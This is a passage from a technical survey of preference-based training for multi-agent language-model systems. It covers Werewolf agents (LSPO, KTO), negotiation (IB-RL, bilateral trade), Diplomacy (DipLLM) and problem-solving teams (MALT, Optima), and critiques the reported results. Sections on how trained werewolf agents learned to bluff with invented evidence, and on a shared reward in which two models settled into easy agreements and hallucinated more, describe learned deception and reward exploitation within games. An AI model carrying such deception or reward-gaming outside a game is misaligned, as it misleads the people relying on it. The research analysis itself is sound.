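| 2 | 63% | 23% | 66% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 72% |

Two more rounds brought the win rates to 76% for the werewolves and 30% for the village, after which Xu and colleagues considered training to have converged. The margins of error are wide, at 7 to 13 points, but both sides improved in each of the first three rounds. The village's win rates are low mainly because this version of the game favours the werewolves.

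They then put four other kinds of agent through the same test:

| Agent | Wins as werewolves | Wins as the village |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (a prompt to reason before acting) | 58% | 16% |
| ReCon (a prompt to consider the other players' perspectives) | 60% | 16% |
| Cicero-like (reinforcement learning over 13 fixed actions) | 66% | 21% |
| Strategic Language Agent (reinforcement learning over candidates from a fixed language model) | 69% | 25% |
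| LSPO, third round | 73% | 27% |

LSPO came first on both sides, but it led the Strategic Language Agent by only 4 points as the werewolves and 2 as the village. With 100 games, the uncertainty in such a difference is about 6 points. All the agents also faced the same opponent, LSPO itself. The table is fair evidence that LSPO beats plain prompting, but it doesn't establish whether LSPO beats the best earlier method.

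The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, are more informative about DPO. After one round, the full method won 54% of games as werewolves. A version without fine-tuning, which picked a strategy from the solver's policy and saw stored examples of it in the prompt, won 47%. A version trained with DPO on statements preferred by GPT-3.5 instead of the solver won 38%. The order was the same for the village side, at 18%, 15% and 12%. These gaps are also within the margins of error, but they suggest that the source of the preferences mattered more than the use of DPO.

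### What a group of statements leaves out

LSPO gives every statement in a group the same value in a given situation. This removes much of the noise of single rollouts, because the solver averages over many games in which players used the same strategy.

In exchange, the labels lose detail. Five groups are too few to give the werewolves a separate strategy for accusing each of the other players. The solution may therefore favor an accusation without specifying a target, which the language model has to choose. The Cicero-like agent had the opposite limitation. Seven of its 13 fixed actions named a target, but it could not add new kinds of action.

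The simplified game also leaves out wording. A careful, believable claim to be the Seer and a clumsy one fall into the same group, so they are preferred over the same alternatives. If a clumsy claim is preferred, DPO makes clumsy claims more likely too. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) addresses differences in wording by using reinforcement learning to reward an utterance for how far it shifts the next player's response.

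Xu and colleagues tested how much the number of groups matters in a four-player game with one werewolf. After the first round, the werewolf won 13% of games when it started with one group, compared with 22% and 23% when it started with two and three. This is expected, because with one group every statement ties and the labels contain no information about what to say. By the third round, all three versions had reached 24% or 25%, so coarse groups may be enough for a game that small. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the test with seven players, who have more to say and more people to discuss.

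### Multi-agent KTO: labels without pairs

Both LSPO and the branching methods need several responses to the same prompt. Ye and colleagues argue that these are hard to collect in a game with many players, where each situation tends to occur once and the player responds once. It is easier to judge whether that one response was acceptable, so they use Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a 2024 method that learns from single labelled responses.

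Let $\rho=\log\big(\pi(m\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid s)\big)$, which measures how much more likely a message has become since training began. Let $z$ be the average divergence between the model and its reference copy. The loss for one message is

$$L=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho-z))\big] & \text{if the message is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-\rho))\big] & \text{if it is unacceptable}\end{cases}$$

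Training raises $\rho$ for desirable messages and lowers it for unacceptable ones. The baseline $z$ serves as the point of comparison, as the rejected message does in DPO. Ye and colleagues collected 12,000 desirable and 8,000 unacceptable responses and set the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to 0.7 and 1, which gives the two kinds nearly equal total weight.

Their game has nine players: three werewolves, three plain villagers, a Seer, a Guard who protects a player each night, and a Witch with one healing potion and one poison. Three kinds of check supply the labels:

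- **Rules of thumb for night actions and votes.** It is desirable for the Witch to save someone on the first night or for a villager to help vote out a werewolf. Abstaining from a vote is unacceptable.
- **The vote that follows a speech.** A werewolf's speech is desirable if the speaker survives the vote, and unacceptable if the speaker goes out or draws more than half of the villagers' votes. The Seer's speech is desirable if no villager votes against the Seer.
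- **A language model as fact-checker.** GPT-4o and similar models mark a speech as unacceptable if it contradicts the observable facts of the game.

When a message isn't compared with another from the same situation, its label depends partly on the situation and so rewards luck as well as judgement. The Seer gets a desirable label for finding a werewolf, but on the first night it has no information to guide its choice, and a random choice succeeds three times in eight. Similarly, a villager whom nobody suspects can say almost anything and receive no votes.

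Labelling actions by the game's final result worked worse than labelling them step by step, in line with Ma and colleagues' objection to comparing whole conversations. In a test with 14-billion-parameter models, Ye and colleagues marked every action on the winning side as desirable and every action on the losing side as unacceptable. The model trained on these labels had an average win rate of 45.8%, below the 49.6% of the model it started from. Training on the step-by-step labels raised the average to 54.5%.

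### Mixed opponents and the 61% win rate

Before KTO, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to imitate expert play. Seventeen experienced players had annotated 331 games with the reasons for their decisions. The fine-tuned models then played against a varied pool of models, which were selected and assigned roles at random. The main text lists the pool as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, and an agent that combines reinforcement learning with a language model. The appendix omits GPT-3.5, Claude and the combined agent, and adds GPT-4o-mini, so it is unclear which test opponents were new to the trained model, though GPT-4o was not.

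In the tests, one model played all six villagers and the other all three werewolves, for 100 games per pairing with the sides swapped halfway. The 72-billion-parameter KTO model did as follows:

| Opponent | KTO model's win rate | Opponent's average against all models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 48% |
| Reinforcement learning plus language model | 53% | 55% |
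| Imitation only, 14 billion parameters | 51% | 55% |
| Imitation only, 72 billion parameters | 58% | 55% |
| Itself | 50% | 61% |

The reported 61% is the average of the middle column. That includes the KTO model's 50% against itself and its easy wins over GPT-4o-mini, and without those two the average is 58%. Ye and colleagues also report relative improvements of 23.0% over GPT-4o and 10.9% over the combined agent, based on the averages in the last column. In direct play, the KTO model beat the combined agent in 53 of 100 games, which could be chance. It won 12 of 20 games against experienced human players.

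The varied pool of opponents helped. A 14-billion-parameter model whose labels came only from games against copies of its starting model won 62% of the time against that starting model, 44% against GPT-4o and 29% against the combined agent. The version trained with mixed opponents won 52%, 63% and 45% against the same three opponents. The two versions were evenly matched when they played each other, so mixed opponents seem to have made the model more adaptable without making it stronger in every match. LSPO trains only by self-play and never exposes its solver to players whose habits differ from the solver's own.

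When a Hunter replaced the Guard, a change that KTO training had not covered, the KTO model's win rate averaged 56.3% and GPT-4o's averaged 56.0%, and GPT-4o won 54% of the games between them. Part of the KTO model's advantage evidently depended on the original set of roles.

Training on these labels also gave the agent habits that an opponent can exploit. Against GPT-4o, the Witch saved the first night's victim in 58% of games before KTO and in all of them afterwards, as the rule of thumb prescribed. In one game against human experts, the human werewolves attacked one of their own on the first night. The Witch used the healing potion on this werewolf, who then claimed to be the Seer.

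The KTO model playing the real Seer had already spoken, in one short statement. The false Seer gave a longer speech with instructions for the Witch and the Guard. The Witch found it more convincing for that reason, and the players voted the real Seer out by six votes to three. Both players had claimed to be the Seer and vouched for someone, so LSPO might well have put the two speeches in the same group and given them the same value. (The village worked out its mistake the next day and won.)

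### How the werewolves learned to bluff

LSPO's werewolves at first hid their role and later invented evidence. In one sample game, the Seer names the werewolf, who then claims to be the real Seer, says it checked its accuser during the night, and asks the last villager to vote accordingly. In later groups of statements, werewolves also defend a suspected partner and shift blame to someone else.

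Werewolves can mislead without claiming a role at all. In another game both of them voted with a villager to remove the Doctor. The next day they blamed the villager for leading the vote against an innocent player. No one had revealed the Doctor's role, so knowing that the player was innocent should have given them away. The one remaining villager voted with them instead. (By the stated rules the werewolves had already won before that vote, since they made up two of the four survivors.)

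Such lies are worthwhile because winning scores 600 points more than losing, while being voted out subtracts only 10 from the speaker's score. Even a false claim that is certain to get the speaker voted out makes up for that penalty if it raises the team's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points. Defending a partner makes sense for the same reason, whereas a werewolf rewarded only for its own survival would often do better to join the accusers.

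Which players share the score matters as much here as it did for the inspector in the seller's game. The werewolves' joint reward covers only the two of them and excludes the other five players' losses. If all seven shared the sum of their payoffs, a village win would be worth 5 × 300 − 2 × 300 = 900 points, and a werewolf win −900. The same solver and DPO would then train werewolves to confess. The actual reward does not favour honesty on the village side either, and in some of its statements the trained Seer conceals its role while quietly protecting players it has cleared.

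Ye and colleagues' werewolves bluff under a different incentive. Their speeches are labelled desirable when the speaker survives the vote, whether or not the team wins, and unacceptable when a werewolf draws suspicion to save its partners. The fact-checker presumably screens out lies that observable facts contradict but lets false claims about hidden roles pass. GPT-4o's Witch poisoned a fellow villager in 48% of games against the KTO-trained model, up from 32% against the imitation model. With 50 games in each condition, this is suggestive evidence of better deception. The other signs, such as how often the Seer checked a werewolf, changed by only 1 to 3 points.

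Neither method had to teach bluffing from scratch, so preference training mostly changes when and how well a model bluffs. False role claims already formed a group in LSPO's first round, and the expert material that Ye and colleagues used for imitation included advice on impersonating the Seer. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared transcripts of Mafia games and found that a language-model detector had more trouble identifying language-model mafia players than human ones.

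Win rates measure this imprecisely, because a werewolf can win by lying well or because the villagers reason badly. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how each accusation changes what listeners believe about the accuser and the accused. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) tests the ability to infer hidden roles separately from the ability to change a group's vote. Measures like these could show whether LSPO's werewolves became more persuasive or only chose better moments to lie.

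## Negotiation and Diplomacy: separate rewards and updates for each side

When both sides of a negotiation learn, the trainer has to decide whether they share a model, whether they learn at the same time, and which words in the conversation each update may affect. In LSPO, the two sides shared one model, which learned to play both the werewolves and the village.

A model shared by both roles needs less memory than two separate models, and what it learns about the game in one role may help it in the other. But an update for one role also changes how the model plays the other, as *IB-RL* points out. Training it to refuse more firmly as the seller may make it refuse more firmly as the buyer too. Separate models avoid this problem. A compromise is to freeze one base model and give each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights.

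Training only one side keeps the other side's behaviour predictable. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed opponent for this reason, and because two learning players can drift into degenerate play together. As with GameTalk's frozen opponent, the player may learn one model's weaknesses. If both sides train, neither faces a fixed opponent, but each side's data become outdated as the other changes.

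Each update should train a player only on the text that player wrote, so trainers apply a mask that sets the loss on all other text to zero. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) uses this mask to train sellers to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 issues. The buyer's words still influence the seller's training because they form part of the seller's next prompt and help determine the final contract.

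### Two models learning from the same dialogues

Isolated Bilateral Reinforcement Learning (IB-RL) trains two separate models at the same time, using GRPO rather than preference pairs. In its main task, telephone sales, a salesperson calls a potential car buyer and tries to get permission to add them on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. The customer's budget and worries are private. Both players are Qwen-3.5 models with 4 or 9 billion parameters, first trained to imitate about 50,000 real calls.

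The two models train on the same dialogues, but the rest of the process is separate:

- **Rewards.** A language model scores each call once for each player. The salesperson's reward depends mostly on the outcome, and the customer's on behaving realistically and deciding sensibly.
- **Normalisation.** Each group that GRPO averages over contains only one player's rewards, from calls with the same scenario.
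- **Masks.** Each model's loss covers only its own turns.
- **Optimisers.** Each model has its own optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight changes, with its own learning rate.

For player $i$, the weight on everything it said in a call with reward $R_i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that player's rewards in the group.

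Two further measures keep training stable. First, the models sometimes face older versions of each other. The current models face each other in 70% of cases, the salesperson faces an older customer in 20%, and the customer faces an older salesperson in 10%. The older version supplies text but receives no update. Second, the customer learns more slowly than the salesperson, with half as many updates and a tenth of the learning rate. In a run without either measure, the salesperson's reward collapsed after about 25 steps and its speech turned into repetitive templates. *IB-RL* removed both together, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

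### What goes wrong when rewards or averages are pooled

To test the separation, *IB-RL* trained one version with a shared reward and another with separate rewards that were normalised together. GPT-5.5, which was not used in training, then simulated 500 customers, and each salesperson called every customer three times.

| 9-billion-parameter salesperson | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded at least twice | Hallucination rate |
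|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.8% | 22.2% | 2.5% |
| Full IB-RL | 89.6% | 63.2% | 8.5% |
| Separate rewards, normalised together | 78.8% | 41.4% | 13.3% |
| Reward shared by salesperson and customer | 38.0% | 9.4% | 23.9% |

With a shared reward, the salesperson performed worse after reinforcement learning than before it. According to *IB-RL*, the two players settled into habits that raised their common score without making the salesperson more persuasive. A customer who shares in the reward for a successful call benefits from being easily convinced, unlike the customers played by GPT-5.5.

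Joint normalisation causes a different problem. Suppose the salesperson's rewards over four calls are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the customer's are 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, but the customer's rewards were also much higher than the salesperson's in the actual training.

| Call | Salesperson, normalised separately | Salesperson, normalised together | Customer, normalised separately | Customer, normalised together |
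|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.41 | −1.33 | −1.00 | +0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.98 | −1.00 | +0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.98 | +1.00 | +1.15 |
| 4 | +1.41 | −0.62 | +1.00 | +1.15 |

With joint normalisation, training makes everything the salesperson said less likely, even in its best call, and everything the customer said more likely, even in its worst. The gap between the salesperson's best and worst calls also shrinks to a quarter of its former size.

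Over a very large number of calls, the constant part of these weights would largely cancel out, because a model cannot make all its possible messages less likely at once. With four calls per scenario it adds a lot of noise. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the pooled mean and standard deviation, the average squared weight on player $i$'s words is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2+(\mu_i-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

For the salesperson above, only 6% of this comes from differences between its calls, and the rest comes from the gap between its average reward and the pooled average. *Dr. MAS* (2026) analyses the same problem in larger groups of agents and shows that a single agent whose rewards are far from the pooled average can inflate the gradient and destabilise training for the whole system.

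### How the players did against new partners

Training both sides brought a moderate gain over the best one-sided training. A salesperson trained only against DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded at least once with 84.6% of the customers, compared with 89.6% for one trained with IB-RL. Across all calls, the success rates were 53% and 59%.

The smaller salesperson model, with 4 billion parameters, gained more from IB-RL. Its success rate rose to 53.4%, from 37.2% for the best one-sided version, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 9.7% to 28.6%. A reward based mainly on the outcome does little to discourage false claims.

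The second task, Deal-or-No-Deal, has no judge. Two players divide books, hats and balls, which each values differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The table shows how often the 9-billion-parameter players reached a deal:

| Player | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2, new to all of them | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a Qwen model | 89.7% | 79.4% | 56.3% |
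| Trained against DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 46.2% |
| IB-RL, first player | 97.4% | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| IB-RL, second player | 97.4% | 92.9% | 70.6% |

The IB-RL players reached these agreements without making generous offers. With failed negotiations scored as zero, they obtained 56% and 63% of their highest possible scores against GLM-5.2, compared with 52% for the player trained against DeepSeek.

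The warning about frozen opponents in *IB-RL* holds for the player trained against the Qwen model, but the player trained against DeepSeek did slightly better with GLM-5.2 than with DeepSeek. It did poorly only against its own copy, and two hard bargainers may fail to agree for reasons unrelated to frozen opponents. The IB-RL players also lost about 26 points when they met their own copies. Together they had settled on an uneven convention in which one got 56% of its highest possible score from a deal and the other got 81%, although the game favors neither side.

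Training against a single fixed partner can also prepare an agent to negotiate with new ones. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against one regulated seller over a wide range of products. The buyer still did well against stronger sellers it had not faced in training.

Training against a variety of partners does not always help. In the telephone task, a salesperson trained against three fixed models succeeded at least once with only 64.2% of customers, barely more than before reinforcement learning. *IB-RL* suggests that what the salesperson learned from each partner interfered with what it learned from the others. In Ye and colleagues' Werewolf experiments, by contrast, mixed opponents made the player more adaptable.

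### Applying the same separation to DPO

*IB-RL* did not test DPO, but most of its design also applies to DPO. DPO needs no group average, and both messages in a pair come from the same player, so the gap between the players' average rewards cancels out. The players' reward scales can still differ. If the values of the two messages in a pair typically differ by 0.1 for the salesperson and 0.5 for the customer, the soft labels with $\gamma=1$ are 0.52 and 0.62, so the customer's pairs have a stronger effect on training. Each player may need its own $\gamma$.

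Pairs of whole dialogues need an extra mask, but pairs of single messages don't, because their loss covers only the message. If the players are separate models, each has its own reference model and optimiser.

DPO does not protect against a badly chosen reward, so training on pairs labelled with a score shared by the salesperson and customer would favour the same easy agreements. The trainer can also run some of the rollouts against earlier versions of the other player. Each message's value is then averaged over those partners, which may favour messages that work on more than one of them.

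### Bilateral trade with private information

Bergemann and colleagues studied a buyer and a seller who bargain over one item for up to ten rounds. Each side knows only its own limit, which is the buyer's maximum price or the seller's minimum. If these are 1,200 and 900 dollars, a sale creates a surplus of 300 dollars. The price determines how they split it, with each side getting half at 1,050 dollars. In about a third of the training scenarios, the buyer's maximum is below the seller's minimum, so the right outcome is no deal. The players make binding offers through separate commands, so a price mentioned in a message is never mistaken for an offer.

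Researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then trained them further with GRPO against a fixed GPT-4.1. The same model learned both roles, playing buyer or seller at random. The roles are unequal. In a tournament of models without this training, GPT-4.1 kept 34.1% of the surplus as a buyer and 57.7% as a seller. Normalising rewards across a GRPO group that mixed the two roles would therefore reward the model for being the seller.

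Imitation made the models tougher negotiators, and GRPO largely undid this. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter model got 22.4% of the surplus in completed deals before training, 40.8% after imitation and 20.4% after GRPO. When it was the seller, its share rose from 32.5% to 60.6% after imitation, then fell back to about its starting level after GRPO.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which adds the player's share of the surplus to points for valid commands and consistent offers. Walking away earns no share, so the reward favours closing deals. The 14-billion-parameter seller's results fit this explanation. When a profitable deal with GPT-4.1 was possible, the seller reached one 97.3% of the time before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after GRPO. Its average share, counting failed negotiations as zero, was at most 34% after imitation and about 40% after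 GRPO. The seller therefore did better on the measure it was trained on, even though it gave up a larger share per deal.

The explanation does not fit the 8-billion-parameter buyer. After imitation, it reached a deal in about 70% of these negotiations and averaged 28% of the surplus. After GRPO, it would have averaged only 20.4% even if it had closed every deal. There must be another cause, possibly that the reward gave up to 1.5 points for commands and consistency but at most 1 for the share of the surplus.

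The reward also gives a share of zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss. When no profitable deal existed, the 8-billion-parameter seller still made a deal in 4.0% of negotiations with GPT-4.1 before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4.0% again after GRPO. Against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, the rate after GRPO was 6.5%. Preference pairs labelled with this surplus share would also treat a refusal and a losing deal as equal. Labelling them by the real payoff, which is negative for a loss, would rank the refusal higher.

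### Matching pennies and players from different training runs

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, trained players on small classic games by combining GRPO with Nash-MD-PG, a preference-learning method other than DPO. The preferences compare combinations of both players' strategies. A combination that reaches the chosen goal, such as an equilibrium, ranks above one that does not, and each player's own preference only breaks ties. Both players share one set of trained weights, based on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and only text that the model generated affects the update.

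In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, which gives each an average payoff of zero. When both players trained, their payoffs were roughly equal. Huh and Mohapatra then trained only the player that wins on a match, partly on its own payoff, against a fixed copy of the original model. With two rounds of messages before each choice, the trained player earned clearly more than its opponent. Random play cannot be exploited, so the fixed model must have been predictable.

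They also paired players from separate training runs, again with two rounds of messages. These players still reached their intended outcomes, whereas the IB-RL players had trouble with copies of themselves. The test was easier, because all the runs trained towards the same stated goals and some of the training rewarded the known correct action. In Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, the players needed extra instructions from another trained language model.

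### DipLLM: values as weights instead of preference pairs

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers compete for 34 supply centres in Europe. Players normally negotiate before giving orders, but Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a version without messages in *DipLLM*. A power may have dozens of units, and there can be more than $10^{64}$ possible combinations of orders. DipLLM, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, therefore writes orders one unit at a time, with its earlier orders included in the prompt. The prompt also names the power, so one model can play any of the seven.

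The training data come from games played by DipNet, an older system that learned from human games. At each position, a search algorithm called piKL-Hedge estimates the value of possible sets of orders while the other powers also adapt. It aims for the policy

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\tau(a\mid s)^{\beta}\,e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $a$ is a full set of orders, $Q$ its estimated value and $\tau$ DipNet's policy, which keeps play close to human habits. This resembles the exact solution behind DPO, with $\tau$ as the reference model, but there $\beta$ divides the value instead of weakening the reference. As with LSPO's solver, the theoretical guarantee of near-equilibrium play does not cover a game with seven players.

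The fine-tuning uses no rejected move. Its loss for each order is

$$L=-e^{q}\log\pi(a_d\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_{d-1})$$

Here $a_d$ is the order for unit $d$, and $q$ is the estimated value of the whole set of orders plus $\beta\log\tau$. If two alternative orders appear equally often in the data and have $q$ values of 1 and 0, training gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. The size of the difference in $q$ matters, as it does with soft labels.

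This weighting has drawbacks that preference pairs avoid. The result depends on how the data were sampled as well as on the values. If the better order appeared three times as often as the other, for example, its probability would end at 89%. The search already chooses good orders more often, so the weighting counts their advantage twice. A position where every $q$ is one point higher also gets 2.7 times the weight, whereas in DPO the quality of the position cancels out. Every unit's order gets the value of the whole set, so a bad order in a successful set counts as much as a good one.

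Xu and colleagues compared DipLLM with Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy system. They estimate from GPU use that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. DipLLM also drew on DipNet and on a value function from earlier reinforcement learning. In games among five systems, DipLLM won 22.3% of the time and Cicero 20.5%. Their scores, based on the squares of the supply centres each power held, were 23.0% and 20.8%. Cicero played without its usual search, and players could not send messages, so the games did not test Cicero's ability to negotiate.

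The paper also reports that DipLLM won more than an equal one-in-seven share of games (14.3%) against six copies of Cicero that did use search. The figures in an appendix are less favourable. There, DipLLM scored 16.7% against Cicero but won only 13.1% of games outright. With a small search of its own, DipLLM won 15.6%.

Xu and colleagues also tried DPO, using preference labels based on game-outcome rewards. Against six copies of DipNet, it scored 1.2%, compared with 29.3% for the weighted loss and 23.4% for proximal policy optimisation. Even without fine-tuning, the model scored 9.9% when it chose orders one unit at a time. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's low score to ambiguous preferences, since a set of orders can look bad because of one unit or pay off only much later. But the weighted loss used values from a search and the DPO labels did not, so the comparison does not show which loss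 is better. A fairer test would train DPO on pairs of orders from the same position, ranked by the same search values.

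## Problem-solving teams: one shared result, separate pairs for each role

When players solve a problem together, each contributes part of the work, but only the final answer gets a score. This is the same credit-assignment problem as with DipLLM's sets of orders.

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) builds a team from three copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A generator answers a question, a verifier criticises the answer, and a refiner reads both and writes the final answer. The joint reward for all three players is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The first answer and the critique receive no separate scores.

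Each player sees the question and everything its teammates have written so far. No player has private information, so trainers can fork a conversation at any turn without holding constant any facts that the next player doesn't know.

### One tree, three sets of pairs

To collect training data, the untrained generator writes three answers to each question, the verifier writes three critiques of each answer, and the refiner writes three final answers for each critique. That makes 27 final answers, which software checks against the known solution. The value of a critique is the share of its three final answers that are correct. The value of a first answer is the average value of its three critiques.

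In one of the paper's questions, Billy shares 12 sodas equally among his siblings. He has two sisters and twice as many brothers, so each sibling gets 2. Suppose the generator answers 2, then 3 (by counting four siblings) and then 6 (by forgetting the brothers), with these invented results:

| First answer | Correct final answers after each critique | Values of the critiques | Value of the first answer |
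|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sodas | 3, 2 and 1 out of 3 | 1, 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 sodas | 2, 0 and 1 out of 3 | 0.67, 0 and 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 sodas | 0, 1 and 0 out of 3 | 0, 0.33 and 0 | 0.11 |

Motwani and colleagues label every output with a value above 0.5 as good and the rest as bad. They then pair good outputs with bad ones that respond to the same input:

- **Generator.** All three first answers respond to the same question, so "2 sodas" beats both of the others. This gives two pairs.
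- **Verifier.** Among the critiques of "2 sodas", the first and second each beat the third. Among those of "3 sodas", the first beats the other two. The critiques of "6 sodas" are all bad, so they form no pairs. This gives four pairs.
- **Refiner.** A correct final answer beats an incorrect one written after the same critique. Five critiques led to both kinds, with two pairs each, which gives ten pairs.

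The first critique of "3 sodas", a wrong answer, led to a correct one in two cases out of three, and the third critique of "2 sodas", a right answer, led to a wrong one just as often. If trainers compared critiques of different answers, they would credit the verifier for commenting on an answer that was already right.

The cut-off at 0.5 discards some information. Critiques with values of 1 and 0.67 form no pair, but critiques with values of 0.67 and 0.33 do, although the difference is the same. Labels based on three samples are also unreliable near the cut-off. If one critique leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, 23% of the pairs they form favour the worse one.

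Motwani and colleagues argue that training on these labels steadily improves the team, and support this with a bound on the sampling error. For 7,500 questions, three samples at each step and 95% confidence, the estimated value of a first answer could still be wrong by up to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing at this sample size.

The MALT paper also derives an end point at which DPO has multiplied the odds of a good output relative to a bad one by $e^{1/\beta}$, or 148 with the paper's $\beta$ of 0.2. That result assumes the good output wins only 73% of comparisons, but MALT uses hard labels, which set no such end point.

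### Benchmarks, and the generator that skipped DPO

Motwani and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train each role to imitate its good outputs. They then trained the verifier and refiner with DPO, each on its own pairs and with its own weights. They left the generator out of this step because DPO lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 52.25% to 51.25%. They suggest that the generator overfitted, since Llama 3.1 had already gone through preference training on similar problems.

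A one-point drop could easily be chance. However, DPO helped when the generator was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model, which has no instruction tuning. With DPO, the generator reached 68.75% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 63.5% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

The main results, in per cent, are for Llama:

| Method | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
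| One untrained model, one answer | 84.25 | 74.50 | 49.50 |
| Untrained team, best of three votes | 87.00 | 79.00 | 53.50 |
| Team with supervised training only, best of three votes | 86.75 | 76.00 | 53.75 |
| MALT, one run | 83.50 | 77.50 | 52.25 |
| MALT, best of three votes | 90.50 | 81.50 | 57.25 |

With three votes, the whole team runs three times and the most common final answer wins. The paper's headline figure, a 15.66% relative improvement on MATH, compares the last row with the first. Most of that improvement comes from voting and teamwork. A better measure of what the preference pairs contribute is the gain over the team with supervised training only, which is 3.5 to 5.5 points.

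The gain also depends on voting. In a single run, MALT did about as well as an untrained team, which scored 84.75%, 77.50% and 51.75%. Motwani and colleagues report that the trained team solved questions no baseline could but sometimes hallucinated, and voting removes many such errors. On harder variants of the GSM8K problems, MALT with voting scored 84.75% and the supervised model scored 76.75%.

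Replacing any one trained player with its untrained version lowered the team's score by 2 to 6 points. With an untrained refiner, the team scored 75.5% on CommonsenseQA, below the 79% scored by a fully untrained team. The trained players may therefore have become less useful to an untrained partner, although scores vary by several points between test samples.

The verifier's critique also matters. Without the verifier, the generator and refiner together scored no higher than the generator alone on GSM8K, 2.5 points lower on CommonsenseQA, and less than a point higher on MATH.

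All the training data came from one round with untrained players. The refiner learned to use the original verifier's critiques but then worked with a different verifier. In the seller's game, a similar change made honest data misleading. Here the players share the goal of a correct answer, so a better verifier is less likely to make the refiner's earlier training counterproductive.

### Optima: rewarding short, readable conversations

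A joint reward can also depend on how the players talk. In *OPTIMA*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained one Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to play both sides of a conversation. In some tasks, each player holds part of the documents needed to answer a question, so they have to exchange facts. In others, one player solves a problem and the other criticises the solution.

To make preference pairs for DPO, the software builds a tree of conversation turns. In each round, it picks a promising turn, plays three continuations to the end, and passes the average reward back to the earlier turns. Eight rounds produce 24 conversations. Two messages with the same history form a pair if their values differ by enough and the better one scores high enough.

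The reward for a conversation has three parts:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}-\lambda_1\frac{\text{length}}{\text{longest length}}+\frac{\lambda_2}{R_{\text{loss}}}$$

The task score prevents short, fluent conversations from ranking highest if they don't solve the task. The length term prevents rambling by comparing each conversation with the longest one sampled for the same task. $R_{\text{loss}}$ grows as the text becomes less probable under the original model, so the last term keeps the players from drifting into a private shorthand.

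Chen and colleagues removed the terms one at a time. These are the results of repeated DPO on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the answer combines facts held by both players. The F1 score measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100:

| Reward | F1 score | Tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 66.1 | 36 |
| Without length | 72.9 | 183 |
| Without readability | 63.0 | 55 |

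An untrained team that used ordinary debate scored 25.9 with 544 tokens. The length term reduced accuracy somewhat here, but when Chen and colleagues alternated DPO with supervised fine-tuning, removing the term lowered the F1 score from 74.2 to 63.5. Without the readability term, conversations became shorter in five of six tests, and the players often left out information their partner needed.

The gains were smaller when neither player held private documents. On MATH, repeated DPO scored 30.4%, while voting over eight answers from a single model scored 35.7% but used about ten times as many tokens.

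### Credit for a partner's work

A joint reward can lower the score of a good message because a partner made a mistake. In one of MALT's training examples, the question is how many new trading cards Marco gets. The generator correctly answers 25. One refinement keeps this answer, and another changes it to 125. The refiner's preference pair correctly attributes the mistake to the refiner, but the wrong final answer also lowers the value of the generator's correct answer.

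The opposite error is to reward a useless message because a partner succeeded. For example, an untrained verifier approved the wrong answer "3 sodas" and praised its clear explanation. If the refiner had noticed on its own that the answer left out the siblings, this critique would still have received a high value.

Sampling several replies to each message reduces both errors. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) explains that this suits language models because software can restart a text conversation from any message to test a different reply. A robot cannot easily return to an earlier moment to try another action, so researchers usually train a model to estimate what would have happened.

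Comparing messages with the same input also makes DPO less likely than supervised fine-tuning to reinforce useless messages. Suppose the refiner solves an easy question 90% of the time whatever the verifier writes. Under MALT's rule, an empty critique then has a 97% chance of being labeled good, and if so, supervised fine-tuning trains the verifier to imitate it. Two empty critiques form a DPO pair only 5% of the time, and each is equally likely to be the preferred one.

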